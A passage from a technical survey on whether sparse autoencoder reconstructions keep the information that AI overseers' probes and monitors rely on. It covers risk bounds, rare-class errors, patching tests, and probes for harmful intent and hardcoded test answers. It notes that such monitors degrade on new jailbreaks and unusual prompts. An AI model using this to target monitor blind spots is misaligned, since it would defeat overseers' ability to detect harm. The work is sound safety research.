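As *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) notes, both orders of the KL divergence have the same quadratic approximation, which can be inaccurate after a large step. Suppose the model gives each of two next words a probability of 50%. If an error changes the probabilities to 55% and 45%, the approximation and both exact divergences are about 0.0050 nats. If it changes them to 90% and 10%, the approximation is 0.60 nats, but the exact divergences are 0.51 and 0.37.

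If F were a multiple of the identity matrix, only the squared length of the error would matter. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how far F is from that. The paper studies steering a model by adding vectors to its activations, but the same matrix describes the effect of a reconstruction error. At four layers of GPT-2 small, the most sensitive direction was typically 49 to 95 million times as sensitive as the least sensitive one. Under the quadratic formula, an error in the least sensitive direction would typically have to be at least about 7,000 times as long as one in the most sensitive direction to change the prediction as much. The effective number of sensitive directions, an entropy-based count, was between 18 and 131 out of 768. In Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B it was only three to six out of 4,096, although the calculation for these models kept just 50 directions.

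Suppose a model is equally sensitive to 20 of 768 directions and ignores the rest. A surrogate's error in a random direction then causes, on average, 2.6% of the divergence that an equally long error within those 20 directions would cause. The usual training objective penalises both errors equally. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that minimising an SAE's Euclidean error need not preserve distances between predictions. Its experiments measure the shape of the activations but do not compute F.

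Wang and colleagues also derive a radius within which the neglected terms stay small. The radius is proportional to the smallest eigenvalue of F in the directions considered, so including a nearly insensitive direction makes it very small. For errors as large as those SAEs often leave, the formula identifies dangerous directions better than it predicts the divergence.

F also depends on which prediction is of interest. If the overseer estimates the probability of harm, p, by applying a logistic function to w·h, the divergence between the estimates from h and from ĥ is about ½p(1 − p)(w·e)², where e is the reconstruction error. Only the part of e along w affects this divergence, and that part may have no effect on the model's next token.

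### Risk from lost information

Györfi, Linder and Walk (2023), in *Lossless Transformations and Excess Risk Bounds in Statistical Inference*, limit the extra risk without assuming a margin, smoothness or a particular readout. For losses between 0 and B, and information in nats:

information gap ≤ B √([I(s; h) − I(s; z)] / 2)

In the proof, an overseer sees only the code z, draws a substitute activation at random from those that share the code, and applies the best rule for full activations to it. Given the code, the substitute has the same distribution as the true activation but is independent of the state. For each code, Pinsker's inequality limits the extra expected loss to B times the square root of half the KL divergence between the joint distribution of state and true activation and that of state and substitute. Averaged over codes, this divergence is I(s; h | z), the information about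 the state that the code has lost. Because the square root is concave, the average of the bounds is at most the stated result.

If the loss function takes values between 0 and 1, a code that loses at most 2δ² nats of information about the state has an information gap of at most δ. Györfi and colleagues call such a code δ-lossless. For example, a code that loses at most 0.02 nats has a gap of at most 0.1.

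*Bounds on the Excess Minimum Risk via Generalized Information Divergence Measures* (Omanwar, Alajaji and Linder, 2025) extends the bound to surrogates that add noise and replaces mutual information with a family of related measures. Some of these measures give tighter limits in the paper's numerical examples. The paper also lets the spread of the losses depend on the state. For losses between 0 and B(s), this replaces B² with the average of B(s)².

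The refinement matters when the high-loss state is rare. Merging activations c and d in the earlier example loses 0.0037 bits, or 0.0026 nats. With losses of 10 and 1, the original bound on the gap is 0.36 and the refined bound is 0.087, slightly tighter than the bound of 0.100 from Le Cam's deficiency. But when the loss for allowing a harmful answer rises to 50, the refined bound is 0.40, looser than the deficiency bound of 0.239.

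Reconstruction error does not appear in these bounds, but Györfi and colleagues prove that if a sequence of surrogates for the same activations has reconstruction errors that shrink to zero, the extra risk also shrinks to zero. This result requires that losses are bounded and that the activations carry finite information about the state. That information is always finite when there are finitely many states.

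The theorem gives no rate, and no rate could hold for all activations. If the second entry in the four-activation example were ±0.1 instead of ±1, surrogate A would have an FVE of 99.98% and still lose all information about harm. A similar example exists for any FVE below 100%, so no fixed FVE is safe for every model and every fact.

Li and Shen found that ranking four layers by reconstruction quality gave a different order from ranking them by information gap, even with the same number of selected features. A layer with better reconstruction could have a worse code for the decision.

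### When nobody knows the readout

The margin bound assumes that the overseer has already chosen w and τ. An SAE trained for general use has to work with scores that nobody has chosen yet, so their margins are unknown. If an error changes a score at all, the decision flips for any threshold between the old and new values.

Low-variance directions are a problem even when w is known. Let V be the variance of the activations, q the share of it along w, and suppose the threshold equals the average score. The average squared margin is then ‖w‖²qV, so by Markov's inequality:

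P(margin ≤ t) ≥ 1 − ‖w‖²qV / t²

The other term in the margin bound is ‖w‖²(1 − FVE)V / t². If q is no larger than 1 − FVE, the two terms add up to at least 1 for every t, and the bound guarantees nothing. In the example with a limit of 7%, at least 97% of the margins exceeded 5, so with a threshold at the average score, the harm direction would need more than 24% of the variance. The weakest truth direction reported in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* had 0.5% of the variance. For a direction that weak, with the threshold at the average score, the bound could help only if the FVE exceeded 99.5%.

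An overseer who knows w can get a tighter bound by measuring the average of (w·e)² directly and using it in place of ‖w‖²E‖e‖². If errors were spread evenly over 768 directions, the measured value would be 768 times smaller. Without a known w, the largest average squared error along any direction of length 1 provides a limit for all linear scores at once, but the overseer still needs the margins. Averaging the error over directions can't replace taking the largest value, because the two equal-error reconstructions in Deshpande's proof have the same average even though each preserves a different target better.

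### An average can hide the rare class

Suppose a surrogate reconstructs 99% of inputs perfectly and returns the mean for the other 1%. If the inputs in that 1% lie at a typical distance from the mean, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 99%, even if they include every hazardous request.

An ideal reader might still recognise the hazardous requests from their shared reconstruction, but not if the surrogate maps them to activations typical of harmless requests. This makes the squared error per request about twice as large, so a surrogate with an FVE of 99% could still map 0.5% of inputs this way.

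For a class that makes up a share π of the inputs, the overall average guarantees only this:

E[‖e‖² | class] ≤ E‖e‖² / π

If the FVE is 99% and a class makes up 1% of the data, the average squared error on that class may be as large as the whole variance of the activations. To guarantee that the class's error is at most 1% of the variance, the overall FVE would have to be 99.99%.

The limit of 7% on flipped decisions has the same weakness. If 5% of requests are harmful, every harmful request could be among those that flip. A useful bound has to condition both terms on harm:

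P(flip | harmful) ≤ P(margin ≤ t | harmful) + ‖w‖² E[‖e‖² | harmful] / t²

Suppose tests on harmful requests alone show an average squared error of 2 and a margin of 5 or less in 3% of cases. With t = 5, the decision flips on at most 3% + 8% = 11% of harmful requests. The overall averages could not establish this bound, because they allow an average squared error of 20 on harmful requests, which raises the 8% term to 80%.

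Such tests need labelled harmful cases. If the decision flips on none of 300 independent harmful requests, the overseer can be 95% confident that the true flip rate is at most about 1%. Where one request in a thousand is harmful, a random sample would need about 300,000 requests to include 300 harmful ones. Deliberately collecting harmful requests takes less work, but the result then applies only to the kinds collected.

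An overseer who cannot identify the important group can examine the worst cases, whichever group they belong to. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, study the largest average loss of any subgroup that makes up at least a share α of the population. When individual losses are known, this equals the average loss over the fraction α of cases with the highest losses. They also show how to estimate the largest average loss for subgroups defined by chosen attributes, such as age and race in a dataset on drug doses.

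Reconstruction error suits this method because it needs no labels, but a small average error can still leave large errors in small subgroups. Suppose the variance is 100, and the squared error is 0.5 on 99% of tokens and 50.5 on the other 1%. The average error is 1, so the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 99%. However, the average error could be as high as 10.5 in a subgroup containing 5% of tokens, and 50.5, about half the variance, in one containing 1%. If the overseer accepts an average error of at most 5 in any subgroup, the guarantee covers only subgroups containing at least about 11% of tokens.

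Prediction intervals have a similar problem. Intervals with the right average coverage can fail systematically in one subgroup (*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, 2024). *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) shows that no useful method can guarantee coverage in every subgroup above a given size without assumptions about the data. Restricting the list of subgroups makes guarantees possible. This gives overseers a reason to name the hazardous classes before testing.

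### When the inputs change

Every average above belongs to one distribution of text. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, trained an SAE for Qwen-2.5-7B on educational web pages and tested it on other material:

| Text | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Educational web pages | 71.9% |
| UN debates | 69.3% |
| Chemistry | 57.1% |
| Russian | 45.5% |

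The size of the drop depends on the surrogate. A public SAE for Llama-3.1-8B explained 67.2% of the variance on the web pages and 65.7% on the Russian text.

If no kind of input becomes more than K times as common, the average squared error can grow by at most a factor of K. The worst-subgroup average with α = 1/K gives a tighter limit, because the worst such shift concentrates all inputs on a subgroup that originally made up 1/K of them. With the errors in the example above, a shift with K = 20 could raise the average from 1 to 10.5. Neither limit applies if an attacker finds a kind of input that never occurred in the test data.

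The margin condition for a single input remains valid under any distribution shift because it doesn't involve an average over inputs. A developer can store ‖e‖ next to each code, which adds one number per token. Anyone who later chooses a linear score can compute w·ĥ from the code and check whether its distance from the threshold exceeds ‖w‖‖e‖. If it does, the full activation would have led to the same decision, even for a kind of input no one had tested. Otherwise, the overseer needs the original activation.

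## Whether the model behaves the same when it runs on the reconstruction

The conditions in the last section limit how much a reconstruction error can change a model's output. Researchers can also measure the change directly by running the rest of the model on the reconstruction.

### The patching test

In a patching test, researchers run the model on the same text twice, once as usual and once with the reconstruction ĥ in place of the original activation h at the chosen layer. They leave the later layers' weights unchanged and compare the two sets of next-token predictions.

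The two usual comparisons are the added cross-entropy loss and the KL divergence. Cross-entropy loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the actual next token across the text, and the added loss is how much this rises after patching. The KL divergence compares the model's whole distribution over next tokens before and after patching.

Suppose the original model gives three possible next words probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%, and the patched model gives them 50%, 10% and 40%. If the first word comes next, the added loss is zero, but the KL divergence is 0.42 nats. When the text consists of samples from the original model, the two measures have the same expected value. On other text, the added loss can be larger or smaller than the divergence, and can even be negative.

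Both are averages, so a change that matters to an overseer may barely affect them. If a model's refusals depend on one token in 10,000 and patching adds 5 nats of loss on each of those tokens, the average loss rises by only 0.0005 nats.

### Loss recovered

Added loss is hard to judge on its own, so many papers report the loss recovered, as Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026) do in *Shaped SAEs*:

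loss recovered = (L_zero − L_patched) / (L_zero − L_original)

L_zero is the loss after zero ablation, which means replacing the activation with a vector of zeros. A perfect reconstruction scores 100%, and one that does no better than zeros scores 0%.

Zero ablation does so much damage that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. Suppose the original loss is 3 nats and zero ablation raises it to 11, slightly worse than guessing evenly among 50,000 tokens. A reconstruction that adds 0.8 nats would recover 90% of the loss, even though it typically cuts the probability of the correct token to 45% of its original value. Against a milder ablation with a loss of 6 nats, the same reconstruction would score 73%.

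In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) suggested measuring how much compute it would take to train a language model to the same loss as one running on a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions. When they replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from an autoencoder with 16 million features, the model recovered 98.2% of the loss relative to zero ablation, but its loss only matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

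The two scores differ because loss falls slowly as compute grows. For illustration, if loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, then in the example with an original loss of 3 nats, a reconstruction that recovers 98% of the loss is equivalent to a model trained with 35% of the compute, and one that recovers 90% is equivalent to a model trained with less than 1%. Reconstructions look worse on this scale, but it is still based on average loss. A model trained with less compute is probably somewhat worse at most things, whereas a patched model could lose one ability entirely and keep the rest.

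Gao and colleagues also compared added loss with squared error. Among SAEs that differed only in dictionary size, the two followed a clean power law, so the SAE with the lower error also added less loss. The relation did not hold when SAEs differed in other ways. On GPT-2 small, SAEs that keep the k largest entries added less loss than other types with the same squared error and sparsity, and the power law could fail when k changed after training.

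### Are SAE errors worse than random ones?

In March 2024, Wes Gurnee compared SAE reconstructions of GPT-2 small's activations with random points at the same distance from the original activations. The reconstructions raised KL divergence and loss about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did. The gap appeared at every layer, and it persisted when Gurnee patched only one token. Gurnee called the errors pathological because they seemed to fall systematically in directions that affected the model's output.

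*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) replies that the random points were an unrealistic comparison. A random direction spreads its length evenly over all 768 dimensions, but real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. The paper uses two other baselines. One moves the activation along the difference between two real activations from elsewhere in the text collection. The other moves it along the difference between two random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations.

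With these baselines, most of the gap disappeared. At layer 6, SAEs with different numbers of active features had nearly the same KL divergence as the covariance-matched baseline. At other layers the match varied considerably, and Lee and Heimersheim did not explain why.

Their reply changes what counts as a normal error, but it doesn't bring the patched model's predictions any closer to the original ones. An SAE error that does as much damage as a step along the difference between two real activations may well alter content that an overseer cares about. The comparison also averages over about two million tokens. Gurnee looked at individual tokens and found that many reconstructions did about as much damage as a random point, while others did far more.

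Lee and Heimersheim also lengthened each error to see when predictions began to change. For ordinary SAEs, the divergence rose much as it did for the covariance-matched baseline. For SAEs trained to preserve the model's output, it stayed low up to a length of about 50 and then rose sharply. The average distance between two activations at that layer is about 82, so these SAEs can make quite large errors with little effect on the output.

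### Linear and nonlinear error

If part of an SAE's error were noise that later layers ignored, removing it would not improve the model's predictions. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tested this by splitting the error in two. They fitted a linear map on 150,000 activations to predict the error vector from the original activation, then evaluated it on 97,000 others. The part the map predicts is the linear error, and the rest is the nonlinear error. Across SAEs for Gemma 2 models, the map explained between 15% and 72% of the error's variance.

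Engels and colleagues then added one part at a time back to the reconstruction and repeated the patching test at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. Neither part is harmless noise, because adding either one back reduced the extra loss roughly in proportion to its size. The linear part may have reduced it slightly more for its size.

At the middle layers studied, SAEs with larger dictionaries had less linear error, but the nonlinear error stayed about the same if the number of active features stayed about the same. If that pattern continues, larger dictionaries alone will not remove the added loss. Larger SAEs also tended to do badly on the same tokens as smaller ones, so an overseer could use a small SAE to find where a larger one is likely to be unreliable.

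The split does not show whether the reconstruction preserves a particular fact. In the earlier example with activations (±7, ±1), surrogate A's error is (0, h₂) and surrogate B's is (h₁/7, 0), where h₁ and h₂ are the two entries of the activation. Both errors are entirely linear, but only A loses the information about harm. An overseer who has only the code also cannot use the linear map to repair the reconstruction, because the map needs the original activation as its input.

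### Dropping and restoring low-effect directions

Another way to divide up an activation is by how much each direction affects the output. Delafrooz Noroozi and colleagues did this for two layers of Gemma-2-2B. Over 1,000 prompts, they averaged the matrix of derivatives that describes how a small change at the chosen layer alters the final layer's activations. They called the 1,536 directions with the largest average effect "live" and the other 768 "quiet". They then trained SAEs on the live part alone, with 40 or 80 active features, and patched the model in several ways:

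| What replaces the activation | Loss recovered, layer 12 | Loss recovered, layer 20 |
|---|---|---|
| The exact live part, without the quiet part | 95% | 92% |
| The SAE's reconstruction of the live part | 93–94% | 89–90% |
| The same reconstruction plus the exact quiet part | 99% | 99% |
| Reconstruction by an SAE trained on the whole activation | 98–99% | 97–98% |

Dropping the quiet directions reduces the loss recovered by 5% to 8%, although the selection was meant to find the directions that matter least. These percentages use the zero-ablation baseline. If the gap between the original loss and the zero-ablation loss were 8 nats, as in the earlier example, 5% would be 0.4 nats.

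Averaging is one likely reason. A direction that raises some final-layer entry in one context and lowers it in another can have an average effect near zero, even though it matters in both. The Fisher approximation avoids this cancellation because it squares the effects. Delafrooz Noroozi and colleagues also note that a direction with little average effect on the final layer may matter at intermediate layers.

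Two errors together can do more damage than the sum of their separate effects. At layer 20, with 40 active features, the SAE's error alone reduces the loss recovered by 1% and dropping the quiet part alone reduces it by 8%, but the two together reduce it by 11%. A developer who tests each simplification separately can therefore underestimate their combined effect.

The 99% score comes from passing 768 dimensions of the original activation around the sparse code, so an overseer who reads only the features doesn't see them. That overseer has only the information behind the 89% to 94% scores. This may still be enough for a particular decision, since probes on the exact live part did about as well as or better than probes on the whole activation.

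### A few enormous activations

Delisle and Tan also ran the patching test on the models in which a few enormous activation entries put most of the variance along one direction. Early feed-forward layers produce these entries, which draw the attention of later layers to the tokens that carry them. The table gives results for six of the models, with the same number of active features in each SAE:

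| Model | FVE | FVE outside the main direction | Added loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.96% | 67.0% | 0.115 |
| GPT-2 | 99.6% | 85.9% | 0.081 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 98.7% | 71.6% | 0.238 |
| Pythia-70M | 98.0% | 88.7% | 0.176 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 95.3% | 79.2% | 0.089 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93.3% | 78.3% | 0.080 |

The Qwen SAE has the highest FVE in the table and the Gemma-2-9B SAE has the lowest, but the Qwen SAE adds more loss than the Gemma-2-9B SAE. Leaving out the main direction makes the reconstruction score less misleading, but the score still doesn't rank the models by added loss. For example, Pythia-70M has the best score outside the main direction and the second-highest added loss.

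Models differ in how sensitive they are to errors, so comparisons within one model are more informative. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B without the main direction, then restored it before patching. These SAEs added 0.065 nats of loss instead of 0.115, a reduction of 44%, while FVE rose only from 99.96% to 99.98%.

The same enormous activations distort a common way of choosing which features to read. Researchers set one feature at a time to zero in the reconstruction and rank features by how much the loss rises. On GPT-2, 47 of the 50 top-ranked features had no close counterpart in an SAE trained from a different random start, compared with about 27 of 50 random features. Many of the top features jointly rebuild the main direction, while their contributions in other directions cancel out. Zeroing one of them breaks the cancellation and raises the loss, even if the feature has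 no meaning of its own.

Excluding features aligned with the main direction removed at most 4% of the features in use. In the affected models, between 77.5% and 96% of the top 50 features then recurred across training runs. Delisle and Tan also tried to make models switch between "is" and "are" by editing five features from each ranking. On Pythia-1.4B, editing features from the original ranking never worked, while editing features from the corrected ranking worked on 32% of prompts. An overseer who watches only the features with the largest effect on loss may therefore be watching artefacts of one training run.

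How much this matters depends on the SAE. In the public Qwen Scope SAEs, the unexplained fraction outside the main direction was typically about 99 times the overall unexplained fraction. Removing the 0.8% of activations with extreme lengths reduced the ratio to about 1.03 at the layers tested. In the public Gemma Scope and Llama Scope SAEs, the two fractions were nearly equal without this filtering.

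### Replacing many layers at once

Replacing every MLP layer is a harder test than patching one layer, which leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The largest replacement that Ameisen and colleagues built for their 18-layer model was a cross-layer transcoder, whose features each read from one layer and can contribute to the outputs of all later MLP layers. It predicted the same next token as the original model on only half the test prompts, with an average normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%.

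To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct the replacement model. At each layer and token, they add an error term equal to the difference between the true MLP output and the transcoder's output. They also fix the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their original values. These corrections guarantee that the network reproduces the original output exactly, so the match provides no evidence that the features explain that output.

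The error terms can account for much of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues draw a graph of how features influence one another and the output, in which every path starts from either the prompt's tokens or an error term. In one example, 61% of the influence on the output came from the prompt's tokens and 39% from error terms. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the share from the tokens was only 37%. An error term has no inputs in the graph and no readable meaning, so an overseer cannot trace that part of the output further back.

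In one of their examples, a user asks Claude 3.5 Haiku for a program that searches for passwords, with the letters of the request scrambled, and the model refuses. Almost everything in the graph at the scrambled tokens is an error term, so the researchers could not trace where the features related to refusal came from. An overseer could face a similar problem, because transcoders are likely to do badly on prompts that are unlike typical text, and attackers are likely to look for such prompts.

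A replacement with no reconstruction error on the training text might still compute its outputs differently and fail on other inputs. Ameisen and colleagues checked for this by making the same changes to the activations of the original model and the corrected replacement. The effects were fairly similar one layer later (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over subsequent layers. The graphs are therefore better evidence about nearby steps than about a long chain of reasoning from prompt to answer.

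### Same answers, different reasons

Suppose one model refuses a request because of a sentence that states a harmful purpose, and another refuses because of a sentence that names a chemical. If the two sentences always occur together, the models give the same answers. Deleting the sentence about purpose reveals the difference, because only the first model changes its answer.

In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) applied this test to eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. Their surrogates are whole models, since an auditor without access to a commercial model's internals might study an open model instead. The main dataset, BoolQ, consists of yes-or-no questions about short passages. For each prompt, they recorded the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the two answers' probabilities. They then deleted one sentence or word at a time and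 recorded the change in log-odds, called the attribution of the deleted text.

Agreement between two models is the squared correlation of their log-odds or of their attributions. The table shows medians over pairs of models:

| BoolQ prompts | Agreement on predictions | Agreement on attributions |
|---|---|---|
| All, deleting sentences | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| All, deleting words | 0.719 | 0.168 |
| Correct answer is "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
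| Correct answer is "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| "True", and both models are right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| "False", and both models are right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

Over all prompts, models agree much more on answers than on which parts of the text support them. Two models that usually answer correctly have log-odds in two clusters, one for each answer, and the distance between the clusters raises the correlation between their predictions. The lower rows of the table show that the gap mostly closes within one cluster, where the log-odds vary less. When both models are also right, their attributions agree more than their predictions do. Even then, an agreement of 0.559 means that one model's attributions leave 44% of the variance in the other's unexplained.

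Similar internals also do not establish that a model will behave the same on the reconstruction. The attention each sentence received was largely similar across open models (median 0.904), but one model's attention explained almost none of the variation in another's attributions (median 0.002).

A surrogate can still be useful for some prompts. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B to predict which passage sentence most influenced GPT-4o's answer. On the one-third of prompts where a single sentence most strongly supported Qwen's own answer, Qwen picked the right sentence 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a rule based on word overlap. On the other prompts, Qwen was right 47% of the time. Choosing prompts where Qwen was confident in its answer did not improve the results.

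The models in these pairs were trained separately, whereas a patched model shares all its weights with the original, so the reasons behind the two models' outputs probably agree better. A developer can check this by deleting each sentence of a prompt in turn and comparing how the original and patched models respond. This needs only the two models' outputs, but it covers only reasons that appear in the prompt, and deleting a sentence can leave text unlike the models' usual input.

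## Whether probes and controllers decide as well from the surrogate

A model can behave the same on a reconstruction that has lost a fact the overseer needs. Researchers use a probe that predicts the fact to check whether it is still there. They do this in three ways, and a failure means something different in each.

### Fixed, refitted and few-feature probes

Researchers train a fixed probe on original activations and apply it unchanged to reconstructions. This tests whether an existing monitor would keep working if reconstructions replaced the originals. A failure doesn't prove that information is missing. Suppose a hazard feature has strength 1 in harmful requests and 0 in harmless ones, and the SAE's sparsity penalty shrinks the 1 to 0.4. A probe with a threshold of 0.5 would miss every harmful request, although a threshold of 0.2 would catch them all.

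A probe refitted on the reconstructions would learn the new threshold. If it still does worse than a probe on the original activations, the fact has become harder to recover with a linear rule. In Li and Shen's decomposition, the shortfall may include accessibility and fitting gaps as well as an information gap.

A few-feature probe uses only a handful of entries in the code, usually those whose averages differ most between the two classes. If it fails, those entries were not enough, but the rest of the code may still contain the fact.

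On any one distribution of cases, the best linear probe on reconstructions is at least as good as the fixed probe, because the fixed probe is also linear. The best linear probe on the full code z is at least as good as the best one on reconstructions, because the decoder computes ĥ from z by a linear map plus an offset. Probes that use only a few features have no fixed place in this ranking.

### A probe that lost three quarters of its score

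A linear score w·h on an activation h is exactly the sum of w·ĥ, from the reconstruction, and w·e, from the reconstruction error. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured both parts for a published probe on layer 20 of Qwen3-8B. The probe separates correct programs from programs that hardcode the answers to visible tests. Its score, which the paper calls the margin, was 3.84 on the original activations and 1.00 on the reconstructions, so the reconstructions kept 26% of it.

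Tiwari and colleagues then removed the 50 features that best accounted for the probe's score. This flipped 32.7% of the probe's predictions on reconstructions but only 2.1% on the original activations. Removing 100 features flipped 4.5% on the original activations, the most for any number they tried. They subtracted the same vector from the reconstructions as from the original activations, so the probe's score changed by the same amount on both. More predictions probably flipped on the reconstructions because their scores were much closer to the threshold. An overseer who ran the experiment only on reconstructions would conclude that the probe depends heavily on those 50 features, when most of its score comes from something the SAE left out.

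The probe was fixed, so the 26% does not establish that the reconstructions lack the information. If every score had shrunk towards the threshold in the same proportion, no prediction would have changed. The result still shows that a developer should check how much of a probe's score the reconstruction preserves before explaining the probe in terms of SAE features, which is why Tiwari and colleagues treat it as a boundary case.

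Their main study used a different model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, and a different probe, a truth probe. The model was instructed to answer factual questions falsely. They judged the SAE adequate there because its reconstructions had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 with the activations and a normalised squared error of 0.21. Those figures describe the whole vector, so the probe's own score needs a separate check, as the Qwen result shows.

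The study tested whether the features that a probe uses also produce the model's answers. Removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1% of the model's true-or-false answers. Removing the 16 features best aligned with that direction flipped about 6%, and removing 16 random features flipped under 1%. Removing 16 features chosen by both alignment and how strongly each feature fires flipped 17.6%. So a controller that edits features should not choose them only by their alignment with a good probe.

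Changing the answers did not make the model honest either. In a test on 800 statements, Tiwari and colleagues removed 16 features that ranked highly both for the probe and for their effect on the output. Of the 90 answers that flipped, 86 went from "true" to "false", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%.

### Detecting harmful intent

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the other two tests in a 2025 study. Their probes had to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, whether or not the model refused them. The training data combined harmful and harmless requests from two public collections. The researchers wrapped some harmful requests in jailbreaks, text designed to get past a model's refusals, and put some harmful text inside harmless tasks, such as counting the words in it.

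A second test set of 3,850 prompts came from other collections, with different jailbreaks and harmless tasks, such as repeating the text in capitals. The researchers evaluated probes by AUC (area under the ROC curve), the probability that a random harmful prompt gets a higher score than a random harmless one. A linear probe on the original activations at layer 20 had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and 0.999 on the new kinds.

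They then refitted the probe on reconstructions from two SAEs, a public one from the Gemma Scope collection and a version with further training on chats. The table gives the loss in performance compared with the probe on original activations:

| SAE | Training prompts | Other prompts of the same kinds | New kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| With further training on chats | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

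Almost nothing was lost on familiar prompts, but even an AUC loss of 0.048 on new kinds of prompts can matter a great deal to a monitor that must rarely raise false alarms. For illustration, suppose the scores in each class follow Gaussian distributions with the same spread, and the overseer accepts false alarms on 1% of harmless prompts. A probe with an AUC of 0.999 would then catch about 98% of harmful prompts, while one with an AUC of 0.951 would catch about half.

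Smith and colleagues conclude that the SAEs discard information about harmful intent. Given the near-perfect results on familiar prompts, the reconstructions of the new prompts may instead retain this information in a form the probe never learned to use, because another pattern was enough to separate the classes in training. Fitting a probe to reconstructions of some new prompts and testing it on others would distinguish these explanations. Either way, the loss is the same for someone who must deploy the probe before the new jailbreaks appear.

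Probes limited to a few SAE features did worse. No single feature could fit even the training set. A probe with about 20 features fitted the training data and did well on other prompts of the same kinds, but it did distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on new kinds of prompts. Further training of the SAE on chats closed only about half the gap. The researchers had expected the opposite, because they thought a probe limited to a few meaningful features would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data and so would work better on new jailbreaks. After this and several other negative results, the team gave SAE research a lower priority.

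Smith and colleagues point out that the comparison was slightly unfair to the SAEs. In an early version of the data, only the harmless prompts included questions. The researchers noticed this because an SAE feature for question marks was one of the best at separating the classes. They then removed such differences from the data, which presumably made the ordinary probe more reliable too.

### Few-feature probes against plain baselines

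Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested few-feature probes much more widely, on 113 yes-or-no tasks such as whether a headline made the front page or whether one sentence implies another. They used activations from Gemma-2-9B, with a check on Llama-3.1-8B. The SAE probes used 16 or 128 features. The competing methods all used the original activations and included logistic regression, nearest neighbours and small neural networks.

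Most of the comparisons simulated a practitioner who tries several methods on validation data and keeps the best. They measured how much adding SAE probes to the options improved this practitioner's test AUC. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test AUC fell slightly. An extra option can lower the test score when it scores best on the validation data partly by luck.

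An overseer's data usually has few examples, a rare class or wrong labels. Kantamneni and colleagues varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024 and the share of positive cases from 5% to 95%, and they randomly flipped up to half the labels. SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement in any of these settings. On eight tasks with inputs unlike the training data, ordinary logistic regression usually did better than the SAE probes.

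One of those eight tasks, detecting the phrase "living room", shows how a probe that uses few features can fail. A single feature had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on French translations, because it did not fire on the French phrase. An overseer would not have learned this from a label such as "mentions of living rooms". Removing features that another model judged irrelevant raised the AUC on this task by only 0.024, so accidental patterns were not the main problem.

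How often SAE probes win also depends on the baseline. Some earlier work had favoured SAE probes that take each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt. On 60 of the tasks, these probes won 19.6% of the time against a baseline that used only the last token, but only 8.7% of the time when Kantamneni and colleagues let the baseline learn which tokens to use as well.

These results concern selected features, so they do not establish that the full code or the reconstruction has lost anything. They are still relevant to how far reconstruction scores can be trusted. Among eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024, newer ones gave slightly better probes, but the trend was not statistically significant. A follow-up post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, warns that reconstruction loss may be a poor proxy for performance on the tasks people care about.

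More recent work has narrowed the difference in some settings. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), probes on SAE codes and probes on the original activations both scored 92.21%. A slower method, which computes each code by repeated optimisation instead of a single pass through an encoder, reached 92.38%. All of these tests used the same kinds of input as the training data, where the DeepMind study had also found little loss. Delafrooz Noroozi and colleagues report that their new SAE design clearly beat other SAEs on the probing tasks in SAEBench, a standard set of SAE tests, but only marginally on the 113 tasks. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) found that SAE features for spotting malicious prompts are susceptible to accidental patterns in a dataset, which is the weakness they were supposed to avoid.

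### Where a sparse code can help

A single feature can be better than a full probe when some of the labels are wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that fires on ungrammatical sentences and compared it with the labels in CoLA, a collection of sentences marked as grammatical or not. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels in a sample of 1,000. On those disputed examples, the single feature agreed with the vote much more often than logistic regression did. A probe trained on wrong labels can learn some of the mistakes, while a single feature is less able to fit them. But the two had about the same accuracy over all examples, so the feature must have done worse where the original labels were right.

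When the overseer has no examples of harm, a detector can learn only what safe inputs look like and flag whatever seems unusual. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) ran one such detector on original activations and on SAE features. On models with at least 8 billion parameters, using the features instead of the activations raised the detector's average AUC from 0.692 to 0.806.

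This is consistent with the data-processing inequality, which limits what an ideal reader can do. The detector is far from ideal, and it can notice unusual inputs more easily when any group of similar inputs activates only a few features. A code that loses some information can still lower the total risk if it reduces the accessibility and fitting gaps by more than it increases the information gap.

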